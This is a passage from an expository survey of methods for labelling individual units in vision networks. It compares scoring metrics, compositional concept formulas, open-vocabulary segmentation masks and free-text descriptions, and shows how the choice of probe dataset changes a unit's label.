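A score can fall when the labels are damaged and still rank a wrong label above the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this more directly, using units with a known function, mostly output units that each stand for one class. With 1,000 units and 1,000 labels there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are right. They measured how well each score ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly 0 for a random ranking.

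| Score | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes only | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
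| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |

The two ImageNet columns are for the same vision transformer. With ImageNet's classes alone, nearly every score does well, because no label is a broader version of another. Once the researchers added broader categories and units for them, one score, the share of active inputs that show the concept, became almost useless. A list of unrelated labels can therefore make a poor score look reliable.

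The top four rows show the scores that passed both label tests, but the margin is small. IoU's average is only 0.010 higher than that of a score that failed, the share of concept inputs that activate the unit. Correlation has a clearer lead and came first or second in nine of the ten settings. These results may not carry over fully to hidden units, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. Output units are trained to match their classes, while a hidden unit may match no label well.

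### What a threshold discards

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute part of correlation's lead to its use of the full range of activations. Suppose one unit has an activation of 9 on dogs and 6 on wolves, and another has 9 on both. With a threshold of 5, the two units look identical. With a threshold of 7, the first unit's activation on wolves counts the same as no activation. Correlation uses the difference between 9 and 6, and researchers don't have to find one threshold that suits every unit.

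But a score that uses every activation can still do poorly. Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank, scored only 0.085 on the units with known functions. For a rare concept, nearly all the ranks belong to inputs without it, where small differences in activity may mean nothing. Ordinary correlation gives more weight to large activations, so a few strong responses can outweigh thousands of faint ones.

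Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that transformers concentrate their most reliable evidence for a concept in a small set of highly activated tokens (vectors that represent image patches or pieces of text). This supports a strict threshold, which keeps only the highest activations, when the aim is to find where a concept is present. However, *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that the highest activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss valuable information about what a unit or direction represents. Leaving out moderate activations can therefore work for locating a dog but give an incomplete description of the unit.

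Cosine similarity also uses the full range, but it is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation, a flaw that neither label test can detect. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 on the test of known functions, while every other score stayed the same. The next layer of a network could cancel out this change. Correlation is the safer choice because it subtracts the mean, so the added constant has no effect.

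### Random changes and real mistakes

One objection to the label tests is that real mistakes are not random. Someone who labels a dog unit "animal" includes cats and horses in the label, and the unit may respond weakly to some of those animals. A score that detects random errors could miss errors that add related concepts.

To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real categories from WordNet. For the output units of a vision transformer, they used the smallest broader category as the too-broad label and the largest subcategory as the too-narrow one. All five scores that had passed still fell in more than 90% of cases, and the scores that had failed for these units still failed at least one test.

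The researchers call the results essentially identical. The verdicts do match, but some of the numbers differ. The reversed version of AUC fell for 17% of units after random additions and for 52% when the label was a real broader category. The size of the category may explain much of the gap, since even the smallest broader category can contain far more than twice as many pictures as the class. In a separate check with random labels, tripling the positives instead of doubling them raised this figure from 30% to 59%. The check with real categories answers the objection for output units, but nobody has a list of correct labels for hidden units. In the main tests, the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct for each hidden unit in the image classifiers, which may have favoured IoU slightly.

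Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good score. A score passes if it falls by just over 0.001, even if that is small compared with the differences between rival labels. Cosine similarity passes even though adding a constant changes its value. IoU also passes, but at Network Dissection's usual threshold, a unit that responds perfectly to a very common concept can still fall below the 0.04 cut-off. The tests also depend on the original labels being correct, so a score that passes can still give a bad result if annotators missed half of the dogs.

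### Human ratings beyond the top images

People can label concepts that a dataset has no labels for, but their errors are a serious problem when a concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Beyond Top Activations* that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show a concept and errors are random, asking one worker about each picture would produce about 38 correct yeses and 11,500 false ones. Even a unit that matched the concept perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.04 with the ratings.

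Rating every picture also costs about $600 for one unit and one label. The researchers reduced the cost by using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture fits a text, to guess which pictures show the concept. They mostly chose pictures for which both this guess and the unit's activation were far from average, because these contribute most to the correlation. They then gave each picture less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. This correction avoids the bias of the shortcut that uses top and random inputs. The method needs about 13 times fewer pictures than random sampling.

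They also combined the ratings using Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If a picture has a 5% chance of showing the concept before anyone rates it, and the error rate is 23%, one yes raises the chance to only 15% and three yeses raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat the three yeses as certain. The starting chance can be the same for every picture or come from SigLIP. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40, to $2.16 per pair of unit and label.

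The main study covered 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, each with labels from five methods. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2. For a rare concept and a unit that is either active or inactive, correlation is roughly the square root of the product of the two shares in the pets example, which are the share of active pictures that show the concept and the share of concept pictures that activate the unit. A correlation of 0.2 could therefore mean that both shares are 20%.

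The winning method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to the newer methods' focus on the top images, which makes their labels too specific, and partly to the uneven quality of their descriptions.

The comparison may favour the winner, Linear Explanations, because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels and the study uses SigLIP to help interpret the ratings. In the first version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues also reported results with the same starting chance for every picture. For the vision transformer, the winner's average correlation was 0.151 instead of 0.238, and the runner-up's was 0.123 instead of 0.186. The top two kept their order, but the lead was about half as large. The ranking of the methods is therefore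 more reliable than the size of the correlations.

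## When the right concept is not on the list

Whatever score is used, the search can only return a label that is on the list. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit that seems to respond to shop windows, in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They tested it against 150 concepts from ADE20K, which do not include "shop window". The best match was "trade name", a label for brand lettering, with an IoU of 0.093. That is an ordinary score for their study, so it gives no reason to suspect the label. If "trade name" had been missing too, the unit's best IoU might have fallen below the cut-off, and the unit would have counted as matching nothing.

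In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) had already examined what is almost certainly the same unit, using a longer list of 1,105 concepts from ADE20K. That list does include "shop window", which was the unit's best single label.

Average scores also depend on the list. When La Rosa and Gilpin used human labels for 150 concepts, the average IoU for the units' strongest activity was 0.070. With an 847-concept version of ADE20K, it was 0.098 in a random sample of 50 units. Part of this gain may be luck, because a longer list offers more chances of a match. Still, a low score is weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept.

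### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas build new concepts from those on the list. "A OR B" is 1 at every pixel where at least one of the two hypothesis functions is 1, "A AND B" is 1 where both are, and "NOT A" is 1 where the function for A is 0. The result is still 0 or 1 at every pixel, so IoU can be computed as before.

One of their units had an IoU of 0.14 with "water" and 0.08 with "river". The IoU rose to 0.15 for "water OR river" and to 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table uses invented numbers to show how combining labels can raise the IoU. In this example, the unit is active on 100 pixels, and the labels for water and river don't overlap.

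| Formula | Labelled pixels | Labelled and active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 40 | 40/260 = 0.15 |
| river | 100 | 25 | 25/175 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 300 | 65 | 65/335 = 0.19 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 180 | 60 | 60/220 = 0.27 |

Adding "OR river" helps because the river pixels include active pixels that the "water" label doesn't cover. Excluding blue removes 120 labelled pixels, only 5 of which are active, so the union shrinks much more than the overlap.

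There are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three of the 1,105 concepts, too many to score them all. Mu and Andreas use a shortcut called beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best few.
2. Join each of these to every concept on the list with OR, AND or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.
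4. Return the formula with the highest IoU.

The search scores about 33,000 formulas per round and can miss the best one if its first part doesn't make the top ten. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, cut the search time for one unit from about an hour to less than two minutes. They use the size and position of each concept's mask to estimate the highest IoU a formula could reach, and skip formulas that can't make the shortlist.

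Mu and Andreas applied their search to all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18, using Network Dissection's activation threshold. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68%, and longer formulas added little. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula reached 0.12, and the best ten-concept formula reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula included bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, but excluded football fields. The unit probably responds to sports grounds in general, which makes "bullring" far too narrow a label.

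### Explaining a unit or fitting the data

A higher IoU doesn't prove that a longer formula is a better explanation, because the score rises so easily. Suppose a formula has an IoU of s, and OR adds some new labelled pixels, of which a share f is active. The IoU rises whenever

f > s / (1 + s)

If a formula has an IoU of 0.06, adding a concept with OR raises the IoU when the unit is active on more than about 5.7% of the added pixels. For a common concept, 5.7% is still good evidence of a connection, since the unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels overall. But if a scene label has only ten images, two images in which the unit is active on 30% of the pixels are enough to pass this threshold. AND NOT raises the IoU when the unit is active on less than 5.7% of the pixels it removes.

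Even the best formula also fails to cover most of a unit's activity. La Rosa and colleagues found that three-concept formulas covered an average of only 15% of a unit's active pixels, compared with 14% for single labels, although the average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08.

OR formulas seem well suited to polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas of up to ten concepts, and judged 31% of the units polysemantic. One of these had the short formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Another 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue.

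The remaining 28 had formulas of seemingly unrelated words, but the images had something in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. A single label for rails might have been enough to describe it. A formula of unrelated words can therefore mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the list lacks the feature the objects share, or that the search has picked up coincidences in the data. Mu and Andreas decided between the first two by looking at the images, so they relied on the viewer's judgement that the labels were meant to replace.

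Scoring the formulas on held-out images, which the search has not used, would help identify concepts that fit only by chance. Fong and Vedaldi did this for single concepts, but the IoUs that Mu and Andreas report come from the same images as the search. If the IoU of a ten-concept formula on new images stopped rising after the third concept, the other seven would probably be chance fits. A researcher could also drop one concept at a time and check whether the held-out IoU falls.

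Testing whether the rail unit is polysemantic requires images of rails on other objects, such as a prison cell, and images of cradles without rails. Held-out images would not settle the question, because new pictures of cradles and buses would also contain rails.

Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. When Mu and Andreas used single concepts as labels, "pool table" was the best label for 15 units, and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique. They take this as a sign that units are specialised, but there are billions of possible formulas, so two units that respond to nearly the same thing would rarely get the same one.

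### Pictures that fool the classifier

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how the network would fail. The layer they studied feeds directly into the network's final choice, so they could see how strongly each unit supports each kind of scene. The rail unit supports "fire escape", and when they pasted a cradle into a picture of a street, the network's answer changed from "street" to "fire escape". Another unit, with the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct", supports "viaduct", and pasting washing machines onto a forest path changed the answer to "viaduct".

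Other networks trained on the same scenes also misclassified some of these pictures. The washing machines led three of the four networks to predict "viaduct". Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed all four predictions. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made only the original ResNet-18 predict "clean room".

These tests are more demanding than a high IoU, because the formulas had to predict what would happen in altered pictures. But the tests used hand-picked examples, and the results depended on the size and position of the pasted object, especially for the cradle. The tests also don't isolate the unit, since AlexNet has different units and made the same mistake about the washing machines. Mu and Andreas suggest that mistakes shared between networks come from biases in the training photographs, and many units could carry such a bias.

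### Activity below the highest values

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activity. La Rosa and colleagues introduced the search over five activation ranges, and La Rosa and Gilpin later used the same search. An algorithm sets the ranges by grouping similar non-zero activations.

In the lowest range, most formulas listed colours and common background, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and many units shared the same few formulas. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the method on untrained networks, which have learned no concepts, and every range produced labels of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activity matches nothing specific. The same control is valuable for any search over formulas.

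In 128 units of a trained ResNet-18, they found default labels for 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest, but for almost none of the higher ranges. In a DenseNet-161 layer that keeps negative values, default labels were most common in the middle range (95%), which contains the values near zero, and rare in the lowest and highest ranges (5% each). Activity near zero therefore seems to carry little information about specific concepts, while strongly negative values may carry some.

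Looking at all five ranges makes many more units seem polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues put the share at about 85%, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. But the two percentages are based on different standards, because La Rosa and colleagues count a unit as having one meaning only if the labels in all its ranges are related. They also note that judging whether labels are related is subjective.

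In another reported pattern, a unit's stronger activity matches specific objects, while its weaker activity matches general concepts such as sky or buildings and often surrounds the object. Interpolation, the usual way of enlarging activation maps, may explain part of this because it puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak. A unit that responds only to windmills would then have intermediate values on the sky around them, and the search could label that range "sky".

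### Masks from a segmentation model

A formula can only combine masks that already exist. In their study of VGG-16 and the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues therefore made masks with a segmentation model, a network trained to predict which concept each pixel shows. The model labelled 36,500 Places365 photographs and the generator's own pictures, which nobody could have labelled in advance.

The model learned from ADE20K, so its list of 1,825 concepts was long but still fixed. Most of the concepts are parts of objects, and most of these parts have no name of their own. Bau and colleagues created the unnamed parts by dividing the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. With 335 kinds of object, this produces 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

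The masks also contain many errors. The segmentation model's mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that outlined every object exactly as human annotators do would therefore average only about 0.23 against the model's masks. The masks are probably better for common objects, because the mean gives rare objects equal weight. Errors can also raise a unit's score, for example if the segmentation model labels a bench as a bed and a unit that responds to beds also responds to the bench.

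### Typing in the missing concept

La Rosa and Gilpin removed the fixed list by using open-vocabulary segmentation models, which combine segmentation with a model that matches images to text. The user types a list of concepts, and the model labels each pixel with the concept that fits best. The search for formulas then proceeds as before. Each pixel gets only one concept per list, so "cat" and "animal" must go on separate lists for a pixel to count as both.

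La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K, which has human masks for comparison, to test whether the model's masks are good enough. For the scene classifier's units, they gave the open-vocabulary model the same list of concepts the human annotators had used. They also tried a fixed-list model trained on COCO. The table shows the average IoU of the best formulas with up to three concepts.

| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed-list model | Open-vocabulary model |
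|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The open-vocabulary masks give slightly lower scores than the human masks in the two lowest ranges and slightly higher scores in the other three. Each column measures agreement with a different set of masks, so the higher scores don't show that the model's masks are more accurate. Smoother masks, for example, might fit an enlarged activation map better even if they followed the objects less closely. In the highest range on PASCAL VOC, however, human masks scored higher (0.077) than the same model's masks (0.051).

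Human and open-vocabulary masks can give similar averages but different labels. The formulas from the two kinds of mask shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some of the differences hardly matter, such as "CD player" against "video player". In other cases the segmentation model was wrong, and it often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In others, the images shared a pattern that had no name on either list, and the two searches returned different substitutes.

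La Rosa and Gilpin traced 12% of the concepts to differences in how broad or narrow the labels were. Another 17% were mismatched concepts that often appeared in the same images, and 19% were mismatched concepts that rarely or never did. The last group is the most worrying because its labels would lead a reader to expect different behaviour from the same unit.

The method is more useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 units in a network trained to recognise bird species, and typed in species, colours, shapes and body parts. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.077, compared with 0.029 for the fixed-list model. The fixed-list formulas kept returning "bird", which reveals very little about a unit because it fits every picture in the dataset. On average, 67% of a unit's strongest activity fell inside the regions these formulas described,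 but the unit was active on only 3% of those regions.

Testing the bird network on ADE20K, which does have human-drawn masks, worked no better. Some units matched "pool table" or "car", with IoUs as high as 0.33, although the network had been trained only on birds.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas. Participants saw regions that activated a unit and rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the formula's concepts appeared in those regions, how many were specific enough, and how many were relevant to the network's task. For the scene network, formulas based on human masks and those based on open-vocabulary masks both scored 3.53 on the first question, and the small differences on the other two were not statistically significant.

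For the bird network, the open-vocabulary formulas scored 4.30 for relevance, against 2.59 for the fixed-list ones. But the fixed-list formulas scored higher on whether their concepts appeared in the regions (3.83 against 3.32). Many fixed-list formulas contained only "bird", so participants had to choose between "none" and "all". The relevance scores also partly reflect the vocabulary, since the names of bird species are relevant to a bird classifier whether or not they describe the unit. The two methods' formulas came from different units, so participants never compared two explanations of the same unit.

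### Errors that a segmentation model brings in

The right concept can still be missing when researchers type in the list themselves. Open-vocabulary models must assign every pixel to a concept on the list, so if "shop window" isn't there, its pixels are assigned to another concept. That concept's mask is then wrong, and so are the scores of every unit tested against it. Adding "other" or "background" to the list helps only if the model learned to use such labels during training.

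Adding a concept can also change the masks of the concepts already on the list, because they all compete for the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore regenerate all the masks whenever they change a list. They also found that the models are poor at masking patterns and other abstract features. This is a serious gap for testing hidden units, because many of them respond to such features.

For the shop-window unit, adding the missing concepts produced a new formula that included them and had a higher IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this process is safe because the search will discard a suggestion that fits worse than the existing concepts. But a user who looks at a unit's images and keeps suggesting concepts until the score rises is also searching the data, so the improved formula needs a test on new images, just like the formulas from beam search.

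### Free-text descriptions

Some units respond to relations that AND, OR and NOT can't express. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. "Grass AND animal" doesn't describe this unit because the two labels rarely apply to the same pixel.

Their method, MILAN, writes a phrase instead of choosing a label. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the unit is active. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what the regions have in common. The researchers trained it on 60,000 descriptions that people had written for about 20,000 units in seven networks. MILAN ranks each description d of a set of regions E by

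log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit. The second term favours specific phrases. If "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, and "grass around animals" has p(d | E) = 0.08 and p(d) = 0.0005, their scores are −1.70 and −1.01. The specific phrase scores higher, although people would use it slightly less often for these regions.

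Hernandez and colleagues compared each method's output with human descriptions, scoring how similar they were in meaning. On an ImageNet-trained AlexNet left out of MILAN's training, MILAN scored 0.38, Network Dissection 0.24 and the logical formulas 0.01. The comparison favours MILAN because it learned from the same kind of descriptions, and because a string of concepts joined by OR doesn't resemble a human sentence even when it is correct. MILAN also makes obvious mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

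CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well every image in the probe dataset fits every word in a large vocabulary. It then labels each unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. Kopf and colleagues compared INVERT with this method.

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN can both name things that no annotator outlined, but neither has a mask showing where those things are. CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, so like other whole-image tests it may confuse a unit for cows with a unit for grass. MILAN uses the position of the unit's activity, but only in the 15 images that activate the unit most, so its description doesn't show how often the unit is inactive on grass near animals or active on something else.

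To measure that, a researcher needs a hypothesis function for the phrase. An open-vocabulary segmentation model could supply one for "splashes of water", and the unit's IoU with the resulting mask would test the description on images that MILAN never used. "Grass around animals" is harder, because the model would have to mark only the grass near the animals.

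## How the choice of images changes a unit's label

Even with a complete list of concepts and a good mask for each, a unit's label depends on which photographs are in the probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by running Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with PASCAL (10,103 images). In the layer they examined, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets, and about half of these received very different labels from the two.

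| Unit | Best label on ADE20K | Best label on PASCAL | PASCAL's label, scored on ADE20K | ADE20K's label, scored on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | tv, 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| 185 | chair, 0.077 | horse, 0.153 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 435 | runway, 0.071 | airplane, 0.189 | not reported | not reported |

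Even a unit with a high score could lose its label when the images changed. Unit 446's IoU with pool tables was nearly five times the threshold for that label, but on PASCAL it was almost zero.

The paper's main text gives the number of very different pairs as 60, but its appendix, which lists every unit, marks 69. Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement of which labels are similar. They treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, and also "computer" and "tv", but treat "car" and "bus" as radically different.

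Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since any two samples of images differ a little. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by resampling one probe dataset 100 times, with replacement, and running Network Dissection on each sample. A unit's most frequent label appeared in 79.2% of the runs for a ResNet-50, 91.3% for a vision transformer and only 27.8% for a ConvNeXt. At the ResNet-50's rate, two samples would agree on the label of at least 63% of units. Chance therefore probably explains part of the gap between ADE20K and PASCAL but not all of it, though the comparison is loose because the networks and datasets differ. The ConvNeXt's labels are so unstable that they mean little even on a single dataset.

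### How the images pick the winner

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the main cause is a difference in what the two datasets show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of PASCAL's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. A difference in these shares, called base rates, can change a unit's label even when the unit stays the same. Suppose a unit is active on half of all dog pixels, half of all cushion pixels and nothing else. In a dataset with 10,000 dog pixels and 1,000 cushion pixels, its IoU is 5,000/10,500 = 0.48 for "dog" and 500/6,000 = 0.08 for "cushion". Swapping the two pixel counts swaps the scores, which changes the unit's label from "dog" to "cushion".

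A low base rate also makes a score less certain. For AUC, Yan and colleagues give a bound on the error that holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of images and ρ is the share of them that show the concept. With δ = 0.05, a unit's AUC for "dog" is within 0.04 of its true value on PASCAL but only within 0.14 on ADE20K, although ADE20K has twice as many images.

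Base rates don't explain every case. Chairs are about equally common in the two datasets (16.7% of ADE20K's images and 13.5% of PASCAL's), yet the IoU of unit 185 with "chair" fell from 0.077 to 0.011. The activation threshold may explain the drop, because it depends on the whole dataset. If horses activate this unit more strongly than chairs do, a dataset with many horses could raise the threshold above the unit's activations on chairs.

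The two datasets also differ in which objects appear together. PASCAL's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show the whole room. A unit that responds to bedding could therefore match "cat" in one dataset and "bed" in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same effect when they used labelled objects to predict the network's answers: "dog" was among the most important concepts for the answer "corn field" with PASCAL, but not with ADE20K.

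Finally, a category may exist in only one of the datasets, or have a different name in each. "Cradle" was the best ADE20K label for four of the 69 units, and its IoU on PASCAL was exactly 0 for all four, as it would be if PASCAL had no such label. ADE20K seems to use "autobus" and "plane" where PASCAL uses "bus" and "airplane".

### Runways and airplanes

ADE20K includes the label "plane", which five other units received, so a missing label can't explain why "runway" was the better match for unit 435. Units 219 and 435 both match "airplane" on PASCAL with an IoU of 0.189, but on ADE20K unit 219 still matches "plane" while unit 435 matches "runway".

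It would be tempting to conclude that unit 435 responds to runways, but the labels can't establish this. If most of the airplanes in a dataset are parked on tarmac, a unit that responds to either one will be active in the same photographs. Masks help less than one might expect, since one cell of a coarse activation map can cover both the wheels and the ground beneath them. The explanations make different predictions only for pictures in which the two are apart:

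| Picture | If the unit responds to airplanes | If it responds to runways | If it responds to either | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane on a runway | active | active | active | active |
| Airplane in flight | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Empty runway | inactive | active | active | inactive |

Airplanes in flight usually appear against the sky, so the test also needs pictures of empty sky, and preferably some of airplanes in museums. We would learn more about this unit from a few dozen pictures of each kind than from thousands more pictures of airports. Editing the airplane out of a photograph is another way to make the comparison.

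### Could the units respond to both concepts?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units do not explain these results. A polysemantic unit that responded to both pool tables and horses, for example, could get a different correct label from each dataset. To check for this, the researchers scored each of the 69 units on both of its labels within the same dataset. Only seven units scored above 0.04 for both, and several of these have labels that naturally go together, such as "water" and "boat" or "table" and "wineglass".

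This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rare concepts can't get a high IoU. At the usual threshold, a concept that covers 0.02% of pixels can't score above 0.04. Dogs would be this rare in ADE20K if they filled, on average, 4% of each picture they appear in. In the example with dogs and cushions, the unit responds equally well to both, but the rarer concept's score is a sixth of the other's.

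For 18 of the 69 units, the PASCAL label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and the score for that label on ADE20K is exactly 0. The ADE20K names for these objects are apparently "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zeros don't show how the units respond to buses, airplanes and trains in ADE20K images.

The PASCAL scores for ADE20K's labels have similar problems, so the question remains unanswered for many of the units. A better test would measure the share of horse pixels and the share of pool-table pixels that activate unit 239, because neither share depends on how common the concept is. The test would need one fixed activation threshold and enough pictures of each.

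### Concepts that are hard to learn

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether a network is likely to have learned the concepts used to explain it. Explaining "bedroom" by referring to beds assumes that beds are easier to recognise than bedrooms. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted as if every concept and scene were equally common.

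The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For a dataset of bird species, the medians were 2.3% for concepts describing the birds and 65.9% for the species. The researchers then took ten random scene classes and, for each, the five concepts that mattered most in one method's explanations. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

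The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained in full on them, whereas the concept classifiers could only reweight existing features and sometimes had little more than ten positive examples. Small objects are also hard to recognise from a summary of the whole picture. The gap therefore doesn't prove that beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. But features from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results, so the choice of features is not the main reason for the gap.

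A useful check on a unit's label is to train a classifier to predict the same concept from the unit's whole layer. The classifier can use every unit in the layer, including the labelled one, so with enough training images it should predict the concept at least about as well as any single unit does. If it can't predict "screen door", a unit labelled "screen door" is unlikely to detect screen doors reliably. The unit may instead respond to something easier that often appears with them, such as tiles. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, which seems right. Even if "runway" and "airplane" are both easy to learn, that doesn't show which of them unit 435 responds to.

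### How often labelled units respond to something else

A label can also fail because the unit responds to too many other things, and the size of this problem also depends on the images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) labelled the 64 units of a late layer in a classifier for ten kinds of scene. For each unit, a program searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for the one that best separated the images that activated the unit strongly from those that activated it little or not at all. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the pictures they found activated the unit, regardless of how many pictures of other things also activated it.

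The paper's percentages appear to count any activity above zero, although the paper defines "activated" as reaching 80% of the unit's maximum. The crosswalk unit had a maximum of 10.90 but a median of 4.13 on crosswalk pictures, so it can't have reached 80% on most of them. Counting any activity above zero, it was active on 89% of crosswalk pictures and 29% of the others, perhaps because of other things found on roads. A unit for central reservations, the strips that divide a road, was active on 96% of pictures with one and 85% of pictures without, so knowing that it was active gives almost no information about whether a picture contains one.

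Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured this weakness. For each label, they reported the share of pictures without the concept that still activated the unit above several thresholds, each a fraction of the unit's maximum activation. They did this for the Google pictures and for 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying workers to add missing labels.

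| Label | Images | Any activity | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | Google | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Buffet | ADE20K | 40.1% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Crosswalk | Google | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Crosswalk | ADE20K | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation | Google | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation | ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |

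The study calls these figures error margins and misinterprets them. It takes the 12.4% for "buffet" to mean that a detection of a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases when the unit is active above 20% of its maximum. But 12.4% is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the unit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet. Only 84% of buffet pictures activate the unit at all, so it would be active on at most about 8 of the 10. It would also be active on about 123 of the other 990, so at least 93% of its detections would be wrong.

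The researchers expected the false-alarm rates on ADE20K to be no higher than those on Google's pictures. At the 20% level, this was true for 28 of the 33 labels, but not for "buffet", whose rate doubled. At the 60% level, it was true for only 15. The rate measured on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, especially for strong activity.

Requiring several units to be active together reduced false alarms. One unit for skyscrapers was active above 20% of its maximum on 21.9% of Google's other pictures, but all four units in a group were that active on only 0.9%. The requirement also increased misses, as the share of skyscraper pictures with any activity fell from 99% for the single unit to 81% for the group.

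### Should probe images resemble the training images?

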